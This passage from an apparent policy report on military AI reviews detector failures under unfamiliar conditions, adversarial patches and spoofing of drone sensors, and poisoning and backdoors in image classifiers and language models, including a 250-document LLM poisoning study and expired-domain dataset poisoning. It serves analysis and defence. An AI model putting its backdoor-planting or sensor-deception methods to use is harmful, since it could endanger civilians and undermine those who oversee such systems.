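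Infrared cameras record heat and work in the dark, but their images differ from one camera to another. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors of flying drones on datasets other than the one each was trained on. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.705 on the easiest unfamiliar dataset to 0.027 on the hardest. When a camera automatically adjusted its contrast, detectors sometimes lost a target abruptly and didn't find it again. Distribution shift doesn't explain all of these failures, since faults in the recordings and labels also lowered scores on familiar data.

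*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, examines the same problem for vehicles on the ground. A detector trained on infrared images from three drone datasets scored 50.8 out of 100 on a fourth dataset with a similar viewpoint, but 25.6 on a fifth, from drones that flew at only 5 to 20 metres. The detector only had to find vehicles, which is easier than telling trucks from buses.

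None of these experiments used a fielded weapon, most of the objects were civilian, and most of the bad weather in *AegisBench* was artificial. An armed force with better images of its targets might get better results. But the drops in performance are large, and they appear across three kinds of sensor and several kinds of model.

### Larger pre-trained models

Developers now often start from a pre-trained model, which has learned general features from a very large collection of images, and adapt it to their task with fewer examples, a step called fine-tuning. In a 2023 footnote, Puscas acknowledged that some newer systems, such as large language models, generalise better, but added that this ability brings other safety problems. If pre-training removed most of the losses above, the 2021 argument would matter much less.

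Pre-training on radar images has not made radar models reliable in new scenes. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. On the standard tests it did about as well as the original network, which was pre-trained on photographs. With the vehicle blanked out, it was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the original, so it relied more on the background. In the new scenes it scored 16.8 per cent, and the original scored 22.8 per cent. The ranking is uncertain, because the official ATRNet-STAR results have SARATR-X slightly ahead (19.5 against 16.5 per cent), but all of these scores are poor. Shaya's suggested explanation, which nobody has tested yet, is that pre-training on radar images teaches a model a lot about the texture of terrain, which is useless or harmful in other places.

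The three detectors in *AegisBench* also started from pre-trained weights, and all three failed in low light. Fine-tuning may be part of the problem. According to *WiSE-OD* (2025), a study of infrared detection, fine-tuning gives strong results on images like the training data but often makes a model less robust on others. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that even modern detectors lose accuracy in unfamiliar regions, and that existing benchmarks can't separate the causes of this loss.

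The models in these experiments are small compared with the largest general-purpose models of late 2026, which might recognise a truck in snow because their training data includes so many images of both. Eker and colleagues point out that common pre-trained models are trained on relatively little infrared imagery, so there is less reason for optimism about infrared and radar. A weapon that processes data on board also has limited hardware, and may not be able to run the largest models. A better model would lower the error rates in the formula, but someone would still have to measure them.

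### More real data

The best training images come from the place where the system will operate. Eker and colleagues treat a detector trained on such images as the upper limit for all their other methods. Armed forces often can't get these images before a war starts. Heslinga (2024) adds that military data are sensitive and hard to access, and that targets change in appearance, so even a good archive goes out of date.

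Even plentiful data may not make an autonomous system reliable. Makers of self-driving cars can photograph ordinary streets as often as they like, yet *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) lists poor handling of uncertainty and latent failure modes among the cars' reliability problems. Latent failure modes are faults that stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger them. Cummings expects AI weapons to have the same problems.

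Training on more viewing angles doesn't always improve accuracy. When Shaya spread a fixed number of training images over more angles, accuracy at a gap of 15 degrees was 57.9 per cent with one training angle, 57.5 with two and 56.3 with three. Each additional angle left fewer images for the others. A much larger dataset might avoid this, but Shaya didn't test one.

Filling only some of the gaps can reduce accuracy on the types still missing images. In another experiment, only 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the other 10 was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when *no* type had images at that angle. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of those 10 types to one of the 30 it had seen at that angle. It had apparently learned that any image from that angle must show one of the 30. The effect was small at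 a gap of 15 degrees. For the drone, adding steep views of enemy trucks but not of ambulances could make it more likely to report an ambulance as a truck.

Tuning a system to perform well at one test site can also make it perform worse elsewhere. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, imagine a weapon trained on images of many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. If its developers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may do worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images.

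### Synthetic data

Deng's primer describes three ways to make synthetic data. Programmers can write rules that generate records, simulate many interacting people or machines, or use a neural network that produces new images resembling its training set. The main benefits are control and coverage. Developers can show a tank from any distance and angle, in any light, and the software labels each image automatically. They can also depict rare events, such as people standing on their roofs in a flood. Because synthetic images may reveal less about real forces and sites, allies might share them more readily.

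Synthetic data can also help developers find a system's limits. Deng describes an experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a classifier did worse on images from directly above than on images from lower angles, possibly because it had trained on pictures taken from the ground. Synthetic images let researchers change only the angle. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) applies the same idea to weather by rendering drone flights in different seasons and conditions while keeping the cameras and flight paths the same.

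The main risk is what Deng calls the reality gap, the subtle differences between synthetic data and the real world. Models often learn to rely on small discrepancies that a person would ignore. Too much synthetic data can also make a system perform worse on real inputs, and a generator can copy or amplify bias in the original data. Deng concludes that synthetic data bring no entirely new risks, but that familiar risks can arise in more places when they are used.

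In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) adapted an image generator using only 8 real training images for each of 15 types of military vehicle. They then produced 150 synthetic images per type, which raised the detection score by up to 8 points. Controlling the vehicle's outline and pose in the synthetic images added about 4 more points, but gave no extra benefit with 24 real images per type. The real training and test images came from the same collection of web pictures, so the experiment shows that synthetic data can compensate for scarce data but doesn't test whether the detector would work in new conditions.

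Eker and colleagues did test new conditions, using unfamiliar datasets. They converted colour images from these datasets into artificial infrared ones and added them to the training data, which raised the score from 50.8 to 60.1 on the dataset with the familiar viewpoint and from 25.6 to 38.4 on the low-altitude one. Training on real infrared images from the same datasets still worked better. One likely reason is that a colour photograph doesn't show whether a truck's engine is hot, so the software has to guess.

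*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites two studies in which models trained on generated images did worse than models trained on real ones, and advises great caution. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on mildly darkened images, recall at the darkest artificial setting rose from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19. The improvement did not carry over to real night images, which tests on artificial darkness alone would not have revealed.

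*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) treats the difference between synthetic and real images as a form of distribution shift. On this view, a developer who adds synthetic images of snow to a dataset that lacks them replaces a large, unmeasured shift with one that is probably smaller, and still needs some real images of snow to check. Synthetic data also can't cover a condition that nobody has thought to include.

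### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to design the system to detect when an input is unlike its training data, and then hold fire or ask a person. This addresses the known-unknowns problem more directly, because nobody has to specify the unfamiliar condition in advance.

The classifier's score is a poor guide, since unfamiliar objects can also score highly. Shaya calls the errors on missing vehicle types "confident" identifications, but the published results show only which type the network chose, not how high its scores were, so a score threshold might have caught some of them. Shaya proposes a check that doesn't depend on the score. The radar's viewing angle is always known, so software can calculate how far it is from the angles of the nearest training images of each candidate type and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

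The same check could cover altitude, season or time of day, but it would not catch a new type of vehicle seen from a familiar angle. Measuring an image's average brightness would probably reveal the darkness that made the detectors fail in *AegisBench*, but measuring its contrast would not distinguish smoke from dust, which harmed detection far more.

More sophisticated detectors compare the whole image with the training data, but they also make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It will flag 135 images, a third of them familiar, and miss 10 unfamiliar ones. The known-unknowns argument also applies to the detector, because its developers can estimate the 90 per cent detection rate only from unfamiliar images they already have, and the rate may not hold for conditions that nobody has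 collected images of.

A warning is also useful only if the system has something safe to do next. A drone that doesn't recognise a vehicle can hold fire, but the surveillance drone at the border can't simply stop. If its camera images are unfamiliar and someone is jamming its satellite signals, it has no reliable position estimate to navigate back by.

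## Spoofing and other deception of sensors

An enemy can deliberately cause errors like those that smoke and snow cause by accident, by sending a system false signals or changing how objects appear to its sensors. UNIDIR's 2023 report supports this with experiments in which stickers and printed patterns made software misread ordinary objects. Later tests outdoors and on commercial products have had mixed results. Some patterns had no detectable effect once researchers printed them, while a printed umbrella made consumer drones crash.

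### Three ways to deceive a sensor

UNIDIR's reports label these attacks inconsistently, so the table sorts them by what happens in the system.

| Mechanism | What enters the system | What goes wrong inside it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| False navigation or communication signals | Radio signals that imitate a satellite, a phone mast or an operator | The receiver treats the signals as genuine and calculates from them | A wrong position, time or command |
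| Physical decoys and camouflage | An accurate image of a misleading object | The software matches the object to the wrong class or to the background, as a person might | A false target or a missed one |
| Computed patterns | An accurate image of a real object with a pattern on or near it | The pattern shifts the model's scores, although a person would still recognise the object | A wrong class, a wrong outline or no detection |

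Popular Science gives the example of an autonomous scout that reads its location from a nearby phone mast. An enemy feeds it false data, and the scout marks the wrong street as a safe route for soldiers. Authenticating the signal might prevent this, but better training images would not, because the scout's cameras and classifier could be working perfectly.

An attacker needs a copy of the model, or a substitute for it, to compute a pattern. Software calculates how a small change at each point of the pattern would affect the model's score for the wrong class, makes the changes that raise this score, and repeats this many times.

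Some tricks that fool software but not people require no computation. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition algorithm classified it as an iPod. Popular Science suggests that a robot clearing a street might similarly ignore a booby trap labelled "soccer ball".

### The experiments that UNIDIR cites

Early computed patterns often stopped working when the camera moved. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising over many simulated views at once. Let x be the original surface of an object, x′ the altered surface, and t a random change of angle, distance or light. The method looks for the x′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

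average of log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ × average difference between t(x′) and t(x)

The first term is high when the classifier outputs the attacker's class in most views. The second term penalizes visible change, and λ sets its weight.

They then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make a standard classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. A printed baseball meant to be labelled "espresso" worked less well, getting that label in 59 photographs and the correct one in 10. Puscas describes the changes to the turtle as almost imperceptible, but Athalye and colleagues note that a pattern generally has to differ more from the original to work in a wider range of views.

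In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. This worked in all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test, and in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. Puscas also mentions a stop sign misread as a yield sign, but that comes from an experiment by Papernot and others in which the altered picture looks the same as the original.

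Requiring a high score before a weapon acts protects some models but not others. In the stationary test, the score for "speed limit 45" never exceeded 0.79, so a rule that required 0.9, like the drone's, would have rejected all of these errors. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, gave the intended wrong answer in only 12 of the 15 views, but in 8 of them its score was above 0.9.

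The researchers had built both classifiers, knew all their parameters, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the rate at which the classifiers chose the intended wrong class fell to 70 and 60 per cent. A working system also has to find the sign before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made this objection at the time, and Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did work on detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reviews the dispute and adds that attacks that succeed digitally often fail in the physical world.

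The altered speed sign comes from a test of a commercial product, described in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). McAfee's researchers put black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3, and the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Tesla models read the limit as 85. According to Popular Science, the car accelerated to 85 mph, but according to The Next Web's *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape* (2020), the driver braked before it reached that speed. Claims Journal (2020) adds that the trick worked only if the driver switched on a driver-assistance function at a certain point in the sequence. Mobileye answered that the tape could fool human drivers too. That seems fair, since the tape makes the 3 look more like an 8, which is closer to forgery than to a computed pattern.

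Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues ran the aircraft experiment entirely digitally in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020). They inserted patches over planes in aerial and satellite images and measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses planes or reports false ones. Because any patch covers part of the plane, they compared each computed patch with a patch of random noise of the same size.

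| Patch | Score with noise | Score with computed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Small, on the plane (a tenth of the width and height of the box around it) | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, on the plane (a fifth of the width and height) | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Large, beside the plane | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large patch almost eliminated detection, but noise alone accounted for half of that reduction, so the small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself matters. A less colourful version, which would be harder to notice, had a much weaker effect. Adhikari and colleagues had not tested a printed patch on a real aircraft but expected a similar effect, and Puscas repeats this expectation.

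### Printed patterns outdoors

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, show why that expectation was optimistic. If each pixel of an aerial camera covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a 2-metre patch is about 36 pixels wide, so most of the fine detail in a pattern 256 points wide averages out before the model receives the image. Printers also can't reproduce every colour.

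They therefore computed patterns within both limits, using colours measured on their own printer. Even in simulation, the patterns' success rate against object detectors was never more than 2.6 percentage points above that of a control patch of the same size. The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the physical test was small and could only put an upper limit of 13.3 per cent on their success rate. The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the decals might have worked as well as predicted without the test detecting it.

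Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a clearer effect on an older detector whose parameters they knew. They filmed a real car from about 40 and 60 metres. A printed patch of 119 by 84 centimetres on its roof cut the detector's score for the car to between 20 and 34 per cent of the normal level. A score of 0.95 would fall to between 0.19 and 0.33, which hides the car if the detection threshold is 0.4 but not if it is 0.15. Strips on the ground around the car worked best in digital tests, but the roof patch was more effective outdoors, so digital tests do not reliably show which design will work best in practice.

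In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked complete drones that follow a person by camera. The tracking software draws a box around the person, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. When the person opens an umbrella printed with a special pattern, the tracker fixes on a small part of the pattern and the box shrinks. The control software responds as if the person were moving away, so the drone flies closer. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone has to halve its distance to restore it. If the tracker then fixes on a still smaller part of the pattern, the drone flies closer again.

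The researchers tested the umbrellas in ten flights with each of three consumer drones, without knowing what models the drones used. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. Two lighter drones that follow at about 2 metres did crash, the DJI Neo in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these products. When the researchers knew the model, their best designs always brought the drone within half a metre, although a person carried the drone in those tests for safety.

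The umbrella was also inconspicuous, as 5.9 per cent of the 200 people surveyed found its pattern suspicious. Military vehicles may be harder to disguise this way. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that an earlier computed camouflage, tested on a 3D-printed vehicle, looked suspicious.

An attack's success against one product is a poor guide to whether it will work on another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial car systems, and 28 of 30 combinations of attack and system had no effect. The other two both involved the same system, on which attacks could succeed every time, so the overall success rate of 6.67 per cent understates that system's vulnerability.

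### The painted buses

Puscas draws on the stop-sign experiment for a scenario in which an armed drone searches for military vehicles. A rogue actor who can't break into its software paints military insignia on civilian buses and various markings on the real targets. The drone classifies the buses as military vehicles and fails to detect the targets. Its remote operators realise that someone has tampered with the scene, so they don't attack the buses and they switch off target recognition. They now trust the system less and need more time to find the right vehicles. Suspicion that a third party was involved could also make it harder to end the fighting.

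The experiment only partly supports this. Eykholt and colleagues had full knowledge of their classifiers, while the rogue actor has no access to the drone's software. The umbrella flights and the commercial traffic-sign tests are closer comparisons, and most designs failed in both. Insignia are also not a computed pattern. They might mislead a model that relies heavily on markings, as the "iPod" label did, but a model that has learned the shapes of trucks might ignore them.

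In the scenario, the operators save the people on the buses, but an autonomous weapon would have had no operator to stop it. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue that such attacks change what human control of autonomous weapons must involve.

The law of armed conflict permits ruses of war, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage and decoys as examples. As Puscas notes, a ruse must not break any other rule of humanitarian law. One such rule is distinction, which requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and attack only military targets.

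In a footnote to the painted-bus scenario, Puscas writes that altering the dataset, as in the poisoning scenario, would violate the principle of distinction. Puscas does not say whether painting the buses would also violate it, but the same reasoning seems to apply because the insignia draw fire onto civilians. Painting the military vehicles so that software misses them looks more like ordinary camouflage.

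A pattern that makes software classify a military truck as a civilian bus would be harder to judge. The Protocol prohibits killing or injuring an enemy by feigning civilian status. If soldiers attack from such a truck, it is unclear whether they have feigned civilian status, since any person who saw the truck would recognise it as military.

### RAND's tests

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, make the main argument against treating these attacks as a serious military threat. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence systems than academic research implies, because such attacks are hard to design and use, and there are often cheaper and more effective alternatives.

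The researchers attached printed patches to a Jeep and drove it through foliage and high desert while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In digital tests, their attacks had cut detection to nearly zero on three models whose parameters they knew. On the real Jeep, the patches caused the models to make errors at low altitude, such as detecting one vehicle as two objects. The patches stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers expected that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work against surveillance from much greater distances.

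Geometry supports this. With the same camera, a patch that barely works from 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to look the same size from 25,000 feet. But the limit depends on the camera's resolution as well as its height, and a sharper lens that helps the model recognise the truck also makes the patch clearer. Small attack drones also fly much lower. Woo and Lee measured an effect at distances where RAND's patches had failed.

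Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar. Adding one reflector to each vehicle lowered a detection model's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56. Even without retraining, the bright spots would attract an analyst's attention.

They also tested software that identifies speakers by voice. It was right 82 per cent of the time on normal recordings, 70 per cent after a computed attack, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent with a reduced sampling rate. The crude methods reduced accuracy more, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the computed attack was designed against transcription software.

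A printed patch does not fool radar or radio interception, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors, though how a system combines them matters a great deal. They discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, even though it had radar, a laser scanner and a camera. Its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement, which it needed to predict that their paths would cross. A simple majority vote between the sensors might also have failed, since two of the three did not detect the pedestrian correctly. The study recommends a system that keeps track of each object even when its classification changes.

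The study explicitly excludes two important kinds of attack. It covers attempts to hide things, but not decoys or other false targets. In the painted-bus scenario, it therefore applies to the trucks that the drone misses but not to the buses, the part of the scenario that endangers civilians. It also excludes attacks that alter the data after a network break-in.

One of its estimates also makes defence look easier than it probably is. If a patch fools the software in 99 per cent of frames, and the video has 30 frames a second, the software will detect the vehicle once every 1 ÷ (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. According to a note, this assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. But successive frames usually show the same patch from almost the same angle, so the errors probably cluster. A patch with the same success rate could let the software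 detect the vehicle in every frame for one second and then hide it for the next 99. The umbrella worked for long enough to pull drones in, and in the drive-by test the software misread the sign in so many frames that a majority vote would have been wrong too.

Other physical experiments have had mixed results. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du and others, who put patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack did transfer to an overhead detector. They also cite Hartnett and others, who found overhead attacks much harder than earlier work had suggested. That finding supports RAND's conclusion but is hardly independent, as Hartnett co-wrote the RAND study. Shrestha and colleagues' own decals also support RAND's conclusion, but only weakly, for the reason given above.

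### Whether attack is easier than defence

Puscas argues that attackers have the advantage, as in cyber operations. In one study of evasion attacks, each version needed fewer than 20 lines of code, and several took an afternoon. Many attack tools are free to download. Drones often share software, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them. Puscas concedes that attacks can be laborious and that defences increase the resources they require.

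An attacker can compute a pattern with twenty lines of code, but to hide a truck in a war, they also have to guess what model the enemy uses, print the pattern large enough, and keep it clean and visible from the right angle. They also have to find out whether it worked, which is hard because an enemy drone that flies past without attacking may have missed the truck or may be reporting its position.

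In a small digital experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much secrecy helps the defender. The classifier's accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 per cent when the attacker had to guess its design and collect separate training data. However, the attacker could change every pixel of a tiny image, which is impossible with paint.

Their experiments also support what Puscas writes about the drawbacks of defences. One defence divided the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. Each model then had less data, and accuracy under attack fell from 18 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 per cent.

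An attack is easier to counter once someone notices it. Retraining a model against a known pattern is often easy, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. They compare this with radio and radar in the Second World War, when it mattered how fast each side recognised that the enemy had defeated one of its devices and how fast it replaced that device. Operators in the painted-bus scenario can notice the attack because the software shows them buses, but when a patch hides a truck, there is no alert to check, and the attack may continue for months.

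*ARMOR* (2026) trains aerial detectors to resist roof patches. It tests their practical value against patterns made without knowledge of the defence, and their robustness against patterns made to defeat it. A supplier who reports only the first, easier test will overstate the protection.

On this evidence, attackers have the clearest advantage in digital tests and against small, camera-guided drones at close range. Their advantage is much weaker when they try to hide a vehicle from distant surveillance that combines several sensors.

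### Electronic warfare and AI-specific deception

Jamming, false navigation signals and decoys, now familiar from the war in Ukraine, are all older than machine learning. False satellite signals that send a drone off course do so by deceiving its receiver, and they would have the same effect on a drone without AI. Reports of navigation spoofing are therefore evidence about electronic warfare rather than AI, even when the drone carries target-recognition software.

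Decoys are harder to classify. When a drone destroys an inflatable launcher, the classification depends partly on whether a pilot or software chose the target. If a pilot chose it from the video, the decoy fooled a person. Even if software chose it, investigators would still have to ask whether a person would have made the same mistake with the same image. To show that a deception was specific to AI, they would ideally recover the images and the model's scores, and check that the model classified the object correctly when they removed the suspected pattern.

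The old and new methods can also reinforce each other. An armed force that expects false satellite signals may give its drones camera navigation and onboard target recognition so they depend less on radio. The enemy then has more reason to try paint and printed patterns.

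## Poisoning of training data, labels and pre-trained models

Poisoning corrupts the data from which developers build a model, so every drone that runs the model has the fault. Paint and false signals, by contrast, work only while a sensor is receiving them. UNIDIR's 2023 report suggests that attackers need large amounts of data to poison a model, but in later experiments on language models and image classifiers, a few hundred corrupted examples were enough. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a poisoning attack on a fielded military system.

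### How corrupted examples change a model

Because training minimises the average error over the labelled images, every image has some influence, including those with false labels. The usual measure of error for classifiers is cross-entropy. If a share q of a group of images that look alike to the model is labelled "military truck", the average cross-entropy over the group is smallest when the model's score for "military truck" equals q.

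Suppose the drone's archive contains 2,000 images of buses, and an attacker changes 200 of their labels to "military truck". If the attacker picks the 200 at random, q is 0.1 for buses in general. A model that fits the data well will score a bus at about 0.1 for "military truck" and 0.9 for "civilian bus", so it still classifies the bus correctly. If the attacker instead picks the 200 buses that have a yellow stripe on the roof, q is 0 for ordinary buses and 1 for striped ones. The model then classifies ordinary buses correctly but classifies striped buses as military trucks with a very high score.

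The version with the stripe is a backdoor, and the stripe is its trigger. According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting such attacks, the model learns the trigger as a strong feature of the class the attacker chose.

Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but experiments show the same contrast. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. When they gave random wrong labels to 20 per cent of the training images, the worst-affected classifier lost 7 percentage points of accuracy and the most robust lost less than 1.

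To create the backdoor, they put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of 5 to 20 per cent of the training images and relabelled those images as one class. The model then assigned that class to 97 to 100 per cent of test images with the square. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within a percentage point of the clean model's in 16 of the 18 tests, and fell by 3.3 points in the worst one. A model with a backdoor like this would almost certainly pass a test of overall accuracy.

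Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, study clean-label attacks, in which the attacker makes small changes to training images but leaves their correct labels in place. In one method, feature collision, the attacker chooses a picture of a truck for the model to misclassify, then alters pictures of buses until the model's internal representation of them nearly matches that of the truck. Training on the altered pictures teaches the model to include the truck in the class "civilian bus".

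Feature collision needs no trigger when the system is in use, but it targets a single known image. A drone's camera will rarely capture a vehicle exactly as it appeared in an image chosen months earlier, so backdoors are probably the greater danger for weapons.

### Ways into the training data

The table lists the entry points that UNIDIR's studies name.

| Way in | What the attacker does | Named by |
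|---|---|---|
| Deceived collection | Shows false or misleading scenes or signals to whoever gathers the data | Kostopoulos |
| Breached training store | Adds, deletes or changes stored examples through a cyberattack | Kostopoulos |
| Altered labels | Changes the classes assigned to objects | Kostopoulos and Puscas |
| Contractors and research organisations | Tampers with data or tools at a supplier | Kostopoulos and Puscas |
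| Outsourced training | Trains the drone to misclassify targets | Puscas |
| Reused public data or models | Corrupts something that many developers download | Puscas |

Kostopoulos imagines an intruder who changes the labels in an image classifier's data so that it recognises ambulances and hospitals as valid military targets. An ordinary cyberattack could do this, because changing labels in a file takes no knowledge of machine learning.

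An attacker can also poison training data without breaking into any system, by changing what the other side's sensors record, but this gives the attacker less control. Suppose an enemy paints yellow stripes on real civilian buses for a year, and the other side's drones photograph them. Annotators correctly label the images "civilian bus", and the next model trained on them may learn to associate the stripe with buses. When war comes, the enemy paints the same stripe on its trucks so that the model will mistake them for buses. This could easily fail, because the model may rely on the many other features that distinguish buses.

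Contractors and annotators already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to insert conspicuous errors, from insiders recruited by a foreign state, who aim for subtle and lasting ones. By the arithmetic above, a recruited annotator who mislabels 200 carefully chosen buses does more harm than an angry one who mislabels 200 at random.

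A company that trains the whole model has even more freedom. It can add a backdoor and then hand over a clean dataset, so the customer finds nothing by inspecting the data. *DeBackdoor* notes that the company can also alter the model's parameters or the training software without using any poisoned images. Puscas uses the term "backdoor attack" only for outsourced training, but anyone who can change enough of the training data can create a backdoor.

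The last entry point is transfer learning, the fine-tuning of a pre-trained "teacher" model into a "student" for a new task. An attacker who corrupts a popular teacher may affect all its students. Puscas also warns that a downloaded model can contain malicious code, which would be a conventional security breach regardless of what the model had learned.

Attackers can also poison a teacher model through the public images used to train it. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and developers download the pictures themselves. When the registration of a listed domain lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different pictures at the old addresses. Han and colleagues cite Carlini and others, who showed in 2023 that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Hershkovitz puts the cost at about $60.

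It is less clear how much of this danger carries over to a student model. Developers usually give the student new classes, so a trigger that made the teacher output "school bus" may have no matching class in a military classifier. The trigger could still distort the features that the student uses, but its effect would then be hard to predict, even for the attacker.

### The scenario of the altered categories

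In Puscas's main example of poisoning, a third party subtly changes the "enemy" and "non-enemy" categories in a drone's dataset, and operators who see a high confidence score approve strikes on civilian buses. Puscas expects this to escalate the conflict quickly, perhaps beyond the operation's original aims.

The text describes changed labels, but its footnote describes changed inputs, and investigators would have to find out which had happened. They could test the model on unaltered photographs of buses. It should misclassify these only if the developers had trained it on the false labels. To alter the inputs, the attacker would have needed access to the video feed or the drone's computer during the mission.

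Even if the attacker changed the labels, it is hard to reconcile subtle changes with the system's high confidence. A few scattered changes would give buses a low score for "enemy", as the 200 random labels show. A high score suggests that the attacker relabelled nearly all the buses, or nearly all buses of some recognisable type. Relabelling that many is not especially subtle, though it may take only one database command.

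Nobody noticed during testing that the drone classified buses as enemy vehicles, probably because the test images came from the same archive as the training images. If the intruder changed the labels before the developers set the test images aside, the test labels would be wrong too, and the model would score well by matching them. Testers can avoid this by using images that somebody else collected, labelled and stored.

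### The 250-document study

Puscas writes that attackers will need "(access to) large amounts of data" for poisoning, or many rounds of trial and error to guess how the system was built. This could mean either that they must corrupt a large amount of data or only that they must have access to it. Evidence since 2023 contradicts the first reading much more than the second.

The most important test is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

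The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with a normal passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce normal text until the trigger appeared, and then gibberish. They compared the perplexity of its output, meaning how improbable each token is, with and without the trigger, and considered an increase of 50 a successful attack.

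The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison, but the attack worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller than for the smallest.

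The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests accompanied by a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product.

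### What the study means for target classifiers

The study did not test image models, so its figure of 250 does not show how many pictures it would take to corrupt a drone. The percentage is even less applicable, since 0.00016 per cent of the drone's 50,000 images is less than a tenth of one image.

Experiments on other classifiers give a better idea of the amount:

- In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for an object detector was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rate levelled off once more than about 0.9 per cent of the training images were poisoned, and normal detection remained stable. For the drone's archive, that would be 450 images.
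- *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) used 500 poisoned images. The network then gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99 per cent of faces with the trigger, and was 98 per cent accurate on ordinary faces.
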